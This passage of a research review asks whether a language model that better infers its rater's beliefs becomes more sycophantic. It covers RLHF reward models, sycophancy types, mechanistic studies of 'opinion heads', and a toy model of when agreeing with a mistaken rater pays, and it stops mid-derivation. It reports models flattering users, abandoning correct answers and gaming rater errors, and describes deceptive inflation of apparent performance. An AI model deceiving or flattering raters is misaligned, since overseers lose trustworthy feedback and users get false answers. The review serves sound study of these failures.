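# Does a better model of the rater make an AI model more sycophantic?

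## Training on ratings, and what counts as sycophancy

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its responses towards what a person believes or wants to hear, at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, flatter users, endorse false claims, and drop correct answers when users object. Many researchers trace this behaviour to training, in which developers reward a model for responses that people, or automated stand-ins for people, rate highly. A response can earn a high rating by being right or by matching what the rater already thinks. So if a model gets better at inferring what its rater believes and wants, does it become more sycophantic?

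*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model knows the right answer, since it answers 6 when nobody suggests anything. It can correct the user or, as in the paper's example, reply that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5. Which reply becomes more likely after training depends on who rates them and what that rater believes. Almost any paid rater would prefer the correction here, but the outcome is much less certain with a drug interaction or a long proof, which the rater may be unable to check.

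### How ratings get into a model

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, and may do so without answering a question in it. When Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested base models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they had to filter out replies in which the model made up further questions.

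Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. The model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating these responses, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If they tend to go along with the user, the model can learn that too, before anyone has rated any responses.

Ratings enter with preference data. A rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the developer stores the pair as "chosen" and "rejected". Because human ratings are slow and expensive, the developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The standard recipe (the Bradley–Terry model) gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that the rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

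σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If the reply "5" ends up one point above the reply "6", the reward model predicts that raters will choose "5", the agreeing reply, about 73% of the time. The formula has no term for whether the arithmetic is right, so correctness affects the score only as far as raters reward it.

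Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the AI model, which the literature calls the policy because it is a rule that turns a prompt into a response. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model, because it trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

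Some developers have an AI judge do the rating. Some add a stage that rewards only answers a program can check, so the user's opinion about 18 − 12 doesn't affect the score. All of this takes much less computation than pre-training. For the largest model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training the underlying model.

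### Sycophancy as reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score in a way its designers did not intend, without improving what the score was supposed to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as one of the major forms, because agreeing with the user reliably earns high reward whether or not the user is right. This view is based partly on studies such as *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found that preference data favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, other things being equal.

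Two different faults can produce this result. The reward model may be wrong about the raters, who would have preferred "6", because it has learned a loose association between agreeable wording and approval. Or the reward model may be accurate, and the raters themselves prefer "5". More ratings from the same people would help correct the first fault but not the second. In the second case, a policy with a better model of its rater might get more reward by agreeing.

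Some sycophancy involves no reward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) put a suggested answer before multiple-choice questions and measured how far it shifted the answers of 13 versions of open models, from base model to release. Every base model shifted towards the suggestion, even though no rater had scored it, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger with a record of being wrong. Reward hacking is therefore only one possible cause of sycophancy, and calling a response sycophantic doesn't specify its cause.

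### Four kinds, and what falls outside them

Factual sycophancy is giving a wrong answer because the user stated or favours it. Replying "5" to the user who believes 5 is an example.

Capitulation requires a second turn. For example, the model answers 6, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model drops its answer.

In social sycophancy, the model excessively affirms the user's conduct, feelings or self-image. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark built on the sociological notion of "face" (the self-image a person wants to keep up in company), uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum judged against the writer, models still took the writer's side 42% of the time on average. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that showed this kind of sycophancy, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we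 missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Some papers call social sycophancy "agreement sycophancy", which readers may confuse with the factual kind.

Perspective sycophancy concerns how a model frames information. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that describes a news article from a liberal or conservative angle to suit the reader's politics, without endorsing anything. This can happen even if the user hasn't stated a view. Jain and colleagues concede that deciding when such mirroring becomes excessive requires a value judgement, and the line between perspective sycophancy and ordinary personalisation is blurry.

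Agreeing with a user who is right, for example that 18 − 12 is 6, is not sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, meaning validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Its automated grader judges whether the user's claim is valid before looking at the response. Mistakes made out of ignorance don't count either, so Vennemeyer and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly when left alone. A model that says "5" because it cannot subtract is not deferring to the user. Sycophancy is harder to identify when the user's opinion is real evidence, such as a physician's opinion on a medical question. One proposal counts as sycophantic only the part of a shift that exceeds what a rational agent would make on the same evidence, but it is then difficult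 to decide what a rational agent would do.

### Why one score will not do

Some of these behaviours are represented separately inside a model. Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated a "direction" for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise by taking the model's average internal activations over responses that showed each behaviour and subtracting the average over responses that did not. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same in early layers (cosine similarity about 0.99, where 1 is identical), but their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. Praise had a separate direction throughout. Adding one direction to the activations increased the matching behaviour and left the others nearly unchanged, so a developer could suppress flattery without reducing false agreement.

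The separation is not universal. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied models that gave way under pushback in two sets of conversations, one about facts and one about opinions. They trained a simple classifier to detect giving way on facts from the model's activations, then tested it on opinions. It scored 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B, so the two kinds have largely separate representations in Llama and a mostly shared one in Gemma. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive instead (warmth, approval-seeking, fear of conflict) and find the three perfectly separable inside a model whose written replies look much alike. However, they induced the motives mainly by prompting the model with personas, and the three also share a dominant common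 direction. None of this work tests all four kinds side by side.

Training also moves the kinds of sycophancy in different directions, which an average across them would hide. Yang and colleagues measured three open model families at each stage of training. In one of them, Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning raised social sycophancy from 48% to 75% and agreement with users' stated opinions from 72% to 85%, but the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under rebuttal fell from 59% to 51%. In the other two families, the three measures changed in the same directions between the base model and the fine-tuned model.

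Even factual sycophancy and capitulation, which seem closely related, occur at different rates. Yao and colleagues tested the same sentence, "I think the answer is X", in two positions. When it came before the question, post-trained models adopted X on 12–52% of the items they otherwise got right. When it came as a reply to the model's answer, they adopted X on 61–100%. Yao and colleagues also report that base models mostly keep their answer when asked only "Are you sure?", which seems to conflict with the 59–78% capitulation that Yang and colleagues measured in their base models. The difference is most likely due to the pressure applied. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, which a base model may treat as evidence.

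There is a further trap in any rate of changed answers. Yao and colleagues split it into firmness, the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one before any suggestion is made, and push, the amount of that lead the suggestion removes. With a the model's own answer, x the suggested one and p their probabilities,

firmness = log p(a) − log p(x) without the suggestion,

push = firmness − [log p(a) − log p(x) with the suggestion].

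The answer can change to x only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. Post-training made every model family firmer, so a released model may change its answer less often than its base model even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

### How loosely researchers use the word

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours they studied by what the response caters to and how openly it does so. A paper can fall into more than one category.

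| What the response caters to | Openly expressed | Through framing, omission or tone |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 44 papers | 11 papers |
| Opinions and values | 30 papers | 16 papers |
| Abilities and character | 12 papers | 1 paper |
| Feelings | 11 papers | 5 papers |

Factual sycophancy and most capitulation fall in the top-left cell, so most of the evidence concerns those two. Perspective sycophancy falls mainly under opinions and framing, and social sycophancy is spread over the lower rows and beyond. Because the term covers such different behaviors, a model's ranking can depend on the benchmark. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

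Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 described behaviours. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed poorly on which behaviours qualify. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

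### Whom a policy might please

A reply might satisfy the user who believes the answer is 5, a paid annotator who may compare the replies later, a reward model that only scores them, or the developer who wrote the annotator's instructions. "Rater" here means whoever or whatever produces the score in training, which may or may not be the user.

For InstructGPT, these parties were different people. About 40 contractors rated the responses, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases. Customers supplied the prompts, and the contractors could not see where a response would be used. The finished models hedged too much, even on simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was because their instructions told contractors to reward epistemic humility. If they were right, the models had learned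 to please their raters in a way that did not help users.

In other setups, the rater is closer to the user, or is the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare three preference datasets. In one, crowdworkers judge replies as if they had written the request themselves. In another, real users vote on replies to their own prompts. In the last, annotators from five countries choose between replies. For the GPT-4o update that was later withdrawn, the users were the raters. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its post-mortem, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI concedes that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

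An accurate model of the rater can make a policy more or less sycophantic, depending on who the rater is. If the rater is a contractor who can do the subtraction, the policy should answer 6 to get a high rating, however sure the user is that the answer is 5. But 5 may get a higher rating if the rater is a user who presses thumbs-up when flattered.

The theory about training concerns what the rater believes, but most experiments vary what the user believes. Yao and colleagues insert the user's guess, Yang and colleagues use invented biographies that include opinions, and Jain and colleagues supply two weeks of a real person's conversations. Changing the user's opinion tests the theory only if that opinion helped predict the score during training. It would do so when users vote on replies to their own prompts, but not when a program checks the answer.

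## What it means for a policy to have a model of the rater

Psychologists call the ability to infer what other people believe, want and feel "theory of mind". A policy's model of its rater is narrower. It is whatever information the policy contains about what its rater believes, wants or will score highly. A policy that writes long, confident answers because raters liked them has some of this information, even if nothing inside it represents a rater.

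### From reading an opinion to predicting a score

If the user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 writes "I think it's 5", the policy only has to read the opinion. If the user instead shows their working on a similar sum, the policy has to infer that they would get 5 here too. Such inferences can go wrong. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) imagines a model that mistakes a user's frustration with their boss for a wish to send a resignation email.

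Knowing a user's opinion isn't enough to predict what they will approve of. A pupil checking homework wants to hear that the answer is 6, even if they got a different number. Street gives the example of a voter who wants to pick the best candidate for their community but prefers answers that don't challenge their political biases. A model that predicts what will please this voter now may work against what they want in the long run, and a thumbs-up button mostly records what pleases them now.

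A policy can also predict what raters in general reward while knowing nothing about the user. InstructGPT's excessive hedging may be an example.

Any of these predictions can improve in accuracy (being right more often), calibration (being right about 70% of the time when made with 70% confidence) or coverage (being informative about more people and topics). Which improvement matters depends on what the policy is predicting.

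| What the policy has to work out | In the example | What "better" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion the user has stated | The user wrote 5 | Finding the right claim despite indirect wording or a long conversation |
| An opinion the user has not stated | The user would probably get 5 | More correct guesses, well-calibrated confidence, more kinds of user |
| What this person will approve of | Whether this user would rather see 5 or a correction | Beating a guess based on the person's usual ratings |
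| What raters in general reward | Whether annotators who can subtract choose 6 | Matching real scores on new prompts, including those that raters misjudge |

Predicting one person's approval can be hard. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of an evaluator's judgements and had them predict that person's other judgements. The predictions clearly beat chance (one in three), but did not significantly beat always predicting the evaluator's most frequent label.

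A policy that always agrees only has to find the answer the user favours and repeat it, whether or not anyone will reward it for doing so. In most experiments the user states an opinion as plainly as "I believe the answer is B", so a policy has almost nothing to infer and can score very high on agreement with a very crude model of the rater. A policy that could also predict approval would have reason to disagree with the pupil with the homework.

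### Asking, probing and intervening

The simplest way to find out what a policy has inferred about someone is to ask it. *Social Priors* (2026) did this for 300 requests for advice, using one model and four variants of it, and compared the stated assumptions about the user with how strongly each reply validated that user. The correlation was 0.31 in the original model and between 0.15 and 0.35 in three of the variants, but it disappeared in the fourth, an antisocial one. A correlation of 0.31 means that the stated assumptions account for only about a tenth of the variation in how strongly the replies validated the user.

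A model's statements may also differ from what drives its behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models that correctly describe another person's mental state do not always act in line with that description. In an example from *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), Gemma-2-9B reasoned correctly about a medical question both with and without a wrong hint from a physician, but with the hint it chose an option that contradicted its reasoning.

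Researchers don't have to rely on what a model says about itself. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used stories in which a character holds a belief that the reader knows to be false. Probes could recover both the character's belief and the truth, so the model represented the two separately. Probes can also find differences that don't show in the replies. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain and colleagues could identify the motive behind a sycophantic reply from its text only 57.8% of the time, far less often than from the model's internal state. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) studied knowledge of what raters in general reward. It trained probes to estimate the feedback signal implicit in the activations of models fine-tuned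 on human feedback, to compare that signal with the preferences behind the training.

However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The representations it finds can also be unstable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work in which representations of other people's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt, while representations of the true state of affairs stayed fairly stable.

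To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the response changes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, pushing the activations towards the character's belief made no significant difference to performance on theory-of-mind questions, but pushing them in a direction that marked a claim as true for the character and false in reality improved performance. So researchers can't necessarily steer a model using a belief that a probe can read. Interventions require access to the model's internals, so most use small open models. They can also disturb functions other than the one researchers meant to change.

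### How a stated opinion changes the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used interventions to trace a user's opinion through the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly, still answered correctly when they reordered the options, and got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. Of the questions that met the first two conditions, Llama changed its answer on 32.8% in response to at least one wrong opinion.

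Each question had a plain version, a version with an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and a version with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped. The letter swap is a control. It also changes the model's answer from D to B, but only because B now labels the right answer. A component that matters in both comparisons probably helps the model pick answers in general, while one that matters only when the prompt contains an opinion probably handles the opinion.

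The researchers then used activation patching. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which updates an internal state at every token. They recorded the state at the last token of the plain prompt, pasted it into the same place while the model was processing the opinion prompt, and let the model finish. If the correct answer returns, the state at that layer was carrying the cause of the error. With Δ as the model's raw score for its original answer minus its raw score for the suggested one,

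recovery = (Δ patched − Δ opinion) / (Δ plain − Δ opinion).

For example, if Δ is 4 on the plain prompt, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or half.

In Llama, which has 32 layers, patching into the letter-swapped prompt did almost nothing before layer 17 and then took effect abruptly. This indicates that the model retrieves its answer from about that layer on. Patching into the opinion prompt began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. So the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and it biased that retrieval.

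Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry out this transfer. When Chen and colleagues patched them one at a time, they found a small group of early heads that mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Probes on these "opinion heads" could read the user's answer clearly but the correct answer only weakly. The researchers had selected questions that drew sycophantic answers, so the rate of such answers started at 100%. Restoring the four strongest heads in Llama to their output on the plain prompt cut it to 13.5%. The signal was spread across more heads in the other models, where restoring ten cut the rate to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

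Ablation is cruder than patching because it sets a head's whole output to zero, which also removes anything else the head does. In Llama, ablating a single head raised accuracy on prompts containing a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points, and never lowered accuracy on plain prompts by more than 6. In Mistral and Gemma, the largest gains from ablating a single head were 16 and 18 points, and accuracy on plain prompts fell by at most about 5. Ablating a small set of heads together removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and reduced accuracy on plain prompts only slightly, so ablation is a possible remedy as well as a way to measure what heads do.

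Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads recurred when the questions had no answer letters, when the user gave the opinion only after the model had answered, and when the user described the answer without naming it (hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element"). The heads are not just copying a word, because such a description shares no words with the answer. They seem to carry a pointer to the option the user prefers, which later layers use to retrieve that option. When the researchers moved an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it boosted the user's answer from the original question only about a fifth as much as an answer-retrieving head's output did.

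"Are you sure?" expresses doubt without giving the model an answer to agree with, and it works differently from a stated opinion. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same for both. Several of the others encoded the model's own correct answer, apparently to suppress it, and the model then gave a different one. Removing the opinion heads would therefore leave much of this kind of capitulation in place. This kind of doubt changed Llama's answers 38.6% of the time, Mistral's 10.7% and Gemma's 0.8%, which was too rare to analyse.

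Most of this mechanism exists before post-training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads in the released Llama model were also among the top ten in its base model. But those ten heads had an average effect of 0.116 on the recovery measure in the released model, compared with 0.051 in the base model, while the answer-retrieving heads hardly changed. Post-training had increased the influence of the opinion, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from ratings and how much from supervised fine-tuning.

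These findings all concern a single opinion on a factual question. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the same heads carry a user's preferences in a long, open-ended conversation. A head that points to the user's answer also does not predict that the user will reward that answer.

### Whether the user's expertise matters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of around 7 billion parameters on MMLU questions preceded by a wrong opinion. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so some of the agreement comes from not knowing the answer.

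If a policy modeled more about the rater than their stated opinion, it might treat a professor differently from a novice. Wang and colleagues had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject, and report that this changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. Their detailed results show a somewhat larger change in Pythia 6.9B, from 51% to 58%, but in Llama-3.1-8B agreement fell slightly as the claimed expertise rose. The models' average internal states for the three levels were also close together. Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't encode the user's expertise.

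Some models do respond to expertise when the opinion comes from someone other than the user. When Wang and colleagues attributed the opinion to a third person, agreement fell by 13.6 points on average, but it was higher for experts than for beginners in Llama (35% versus 24%) and Qwen2.5-7B (34% versus 23%). Joswin and colleagues also used the third person, with medical questions and the hint placed after the question. Llama's accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% when a board-certified physician backed a wrong answer, and the drop shrank with each lower level of expertise, down to a first-year medical student.

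Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, likewise report that models yield more to a user they perceive as an expert, but the users in their prompts cite an attending physician or a panel of economists rather than claiming expertise themselves. So models can rank sources by authority, as base models already do, but the small models in these tests seem to give little weight to authority that users claim for themselves.

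Wang and colleagues' method of looking for expertise inside the models may also have missed it. Joswin and colleagues took the difference between a model's internal state with and without the physician's hint. Adding each question's own difference back reproduced 63–82% of the changed answers, but adding the average difference over all questions did no better than adding a random one. A comparison of averages can therefore overlook an effect that is specific to each question.

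### A belief as evidence or as a target

A policy can move towards a user's belief because it treats the belief as evidence, since the user may know something, or because it treats the belief as a target, since matching it earns reward whether or not the belief is true. The policy has to read the opinion in both cases, so finding an opinion head doesn't show which is happening. But evidence should count for more when the source is reliable, for less when the model is already certain, and equally whoever will read the answer. A target should matter most when the person who holds the belief also rates the answer.

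In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use a third party as a control when measuring sycophancy. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named third party who believes the outcome will happen, and then with a user who believes it. The third party's opinion is also evidence, but the model has less incentive to agree with a stranger. They count the additional shift in probability when the user holds the opinion as sycophancy.

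To see how this works with invented numbers, let X be a negotiation ending in a deal, and let the evidence E be that the seller has lowered the price. The model gives X a probability of 0.40 before it sees E. It puts the chance of a lower price at 0.70 if a deal is coming and at 0.40 if not. By Bayes' rule its new estimate should be

P(X | E) = (0.70 × 0.40) / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54.

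Suppose the model does answer 0.54, but answers 0.60 when the prompt adds that Emma expects a deal, and 0.75 when it adds instead that the user expects one. In log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), Emma's opinion raises the answer by 0.25. Attributing the opinion to the user instead raises it by a further 0.69, which doubles the odds. The shift for Emma may be a sensible response to evidence, but the further shift is hard to justify unless the user knows more than Emma.

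Atwell and colleagues ran the comparison on forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgements and judgements of what a culture finds acceptable. When they asked each model directly for a probability, the average shifts in log odds were as follows.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift for the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
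| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In every model, the user's opinion had a statistically significant effect beyond that of a third party's opinion, but the size of this extra effect varied widely. It would move an estimate of 0.50 to 0.76 in the smallest Llama, but only to 0.52 in GPT-4o mini. The third party's opinion alone produced about four fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift.

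The numbers depend on how the researchers questioned the models. When they sampled five answers per question, Claude Haiku 4.5's shifts became 0.06 and 0.12. When they asked GPT-4o mini how many times out of ten it would call the outcome true, its average departure from Bayes' rule rose from 0.20 to 0.42.

The control can also understate or overstate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues suspect that quoting a single supporter hints at the user's own leaning, which would hide some sycophancy in the third-party shift. But a model might reasonably assume that a user who describes a situation knows more about it than a stranger does, in which case part of the user's extra effect is a response to evidence. Atwell and colleagues' Bayesian benchmark also leaves the opinion out, so it counts even a small, sensible adjustment as an error.

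Guo and colleagues tested whether models are less likely to change an answer when they are certain of it. They sampled each answer 50 or 100 times, treated the model as certain if it always chose the same option, and then suggested a different, wrong one. Depending on the subject, the seven models switched answers on average 10–29% of the time when certain and 30–40% when not. One would expect this difference if models treat suggestions as evidence. Guo and colleagues attribute the switching under certainty to sycophancy learned in training. But they tested no base models, and a model that gives the same answer 100 times may still not be certain.

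In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how much different sources sway newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). A false claim moved these models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which agrees with the result in *BASIL*. But credible sources such as experts and textbooks moved them far more than the user did. Sources also had more influence when their stated record of being right was better. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source.

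Models that deferred less to users also deferred less to credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed credible sources less often (27% against 98%), including when the source was right. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights selected using only examples of sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

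The experiment also varied who would read the answer. One prompt stated that the user would see it and could respond, and another that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. A side task tested whether the models could use information about the audience, by letting them earn more points if they took it into account. The result counts against the idea that these models agree in order to win the user's immediate approval. But both prompts stated that the score depended only on factual correctness, so neither offered any reward for agreeing. And if training rewarded a policy for matching users' beliefs, it may have learned a habit of agreement that persists regardless of who reads the answer.

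## The argument that a better model of the rater pays, premise by premise

The worry that a better-informed policy will be more sycophantic rests on four premises:

1. Raters are sometimes wrong.
2. The reward follows what raters believe.
3. The policy can tell what they believe.
4. Training finds ways to use this knowledge and strengthens them.

If all four premises hold, the policy gains by giving a false answer when it can tell that the rater believes that answer, and a better model of the rater helps it recognise more of these cases. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a similar incentive among people. When a firm relies on a supervisor's subjective judgement of performance, workers gain by conforming to the supervisor's opinion. The firm may even do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest.

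### How accurate the policy has to be

A toy model with invented numbers shows when agreeing pays. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the policy knows which is true, and the rater believes one of them. The reward is w if the answer is true, plus 1 − w if it matches the rater's belief. The weight w stands for anything that rewards truth directly, such as a program that checks the answer. Let p be the probability, given everything the policy can see, that this rater holds the false belief. The expected rewards are

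true answer: w + (1 − w)(1 − p),

false answer: (1 − w)p.

The false answer earns more when (1 − w)(2p − 1) > w, which rearranges to

p > 1 / (2(1 − w)).

If only the rater's belief counts (w = 0), the policy should give the false answer whenever it thinks the rater is more likely wrong than right. If truth has half the weight (w = 0.5), the false answer has the higher expected reward only if p, the probability that the rater is wrong, exceeds 1, which is impossible.

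Now suppose that raters are wrong on 20% of questions, and that the policy reads a rater's belief correctly with probability a, whichever belief the rater holds. When the policy reads a false belief, Bayes' rule gives

p = 0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8(1 − a)).

With a = 0.7, p is only 0.37. Most raters are right, so an apparent error is more likely to be a misreading by the policy. With this p, the condition above means that the policy gains from giving the false answer only if a > 0.8 / (1 − 0.4w).

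| Weight on truth (w) | p must exceed | Reading accuracy must exceed | Most the policy can gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 89% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 (impossible) | 100% (impossible) | 0 |

The last column compares a policy that reads every rater perfectly with one that always tells the truth.

In this model, sycophancy jumps when accuracy passes a threshold. With w = 0, the threshold is 80%. At 79% accuracy in reading beliefs, a policy does best by always telling the truth. Just above 80%, it does best by giving the false answer whenever it reads a false belief, which happens on 32% of questions. Half of those false answers go to raters who would have preferred the truth. That share falls as accuracy rises further, and at 100% the policy gives false answers on 20% of questions, all to raters who believe them. So false answers that match the rater's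 belief rise from 16% to 20% of questions, even though false answers overall become less common.

The condition on p applies to each case separately, so a policy can gain by agreeing with some raters even if it is poor at judging what raters think on average. If the rater is the user and writes "I think it's 5", p is close to 1. The toy policy would then defer every time unless w was at least about half. Real models defer less consistently. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work on medical and mathematical questions in which models went from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. One possible reason for the difference is that the users in such tests are not the people who rated the models in training.

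Several assumptions do a lot of work here:

- **Two options.** With more options, the policy has to know which mistake the rater makes. A particular false answer pays when (1 − w) times its lead over the truth in the rater's likely beliefs exceeds w. This can happen even if the rater probably doesn't believe it, as long as the rater is even less likely to believe the truth.
- **A policy that knows the truth.** If the policy is right 70% of the time and raters are right 80% of the time, following the rater may make its answers more accurate. Agreement is then partly a sensible use of evidence.
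- **Fixed beliefs.** A good explanation might change the rater's mind. If it convinces half of the mistaken raters, the threshold for p at w = 0 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A persuasive argument for the false answer would lower it.
- **No penalty for drift.** Real training penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, which turns the threshold into a slope. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the false answer by e^(d/β), where d is that answer's lead in expected reward. If d is 0.2 and β is 0.1, a false answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time becomes one that the policy gives about 7% of the time.

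### Raters are sometimes wrong

Hardly anyone disputes this premise, but raters go wrong in different ways. They may not see what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Raters may also see everything but lack the skill to judge it, as with a long proof. According to *RLHS* (2025), raters also mispredict what will happen when the user acts on the advice after the conversation ends.

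Developers can make raters harder to fool by hiring better ones, giving them more time and training them to spot flattery. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) expects such measures to make models behave better in everyday situations. But she argues that they don't remove the incentive to exploit raters' errors, because the policy can still gain from whichever errors remain. For honesty to earn even as much reward as exploitation, training would have to contain no situation in which the policy could tell that dishonesty would earn more.

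Cotra's reply shows that the incentive remains when raters are more accurate, but in the toy model it becomes much weaker. If raters are wrong on 1% of questions instead of 20%, the most a policy can gain by matching their beliefs falls from 0.20 to 0.01 per question, and with w = 0 it must predict those beliefs with more than 99% accuracy to gain anything. The policy can still gain from a rare error that it can identify with near certainty, perhaps because most raters share the error or because the rater has stated it.

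### The reward follows what raters believe

A rater can only score a response by how good it seems, and preference data tend to favour agreement with the user, as Yao and colleagues also note.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the case where the rater sees only part of what the policy did. The true value of a sequence of events s is G(s). The rater sees only an observation of the sequence, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and gives a rating equal to the average of G under that belief. This average, G_obs(s), is the sequence's apparent value. A standard reward model with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs instead of G. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest average apparent value, J_obs, even if another policy has a higher average true value, J.

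The rater can err in two directions:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)),

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here a truly optimal one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more on average than they do the reference policy, and its apparent value is higher. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less, but its true value is lower. In other words, it gives up too much true value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, leaving no time to plan the next step.

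Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Take a policy that is optimal in appearance but not in truth, and another that is optimal in truth but not in appearance. Relative to the truly optimal policy, the other must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

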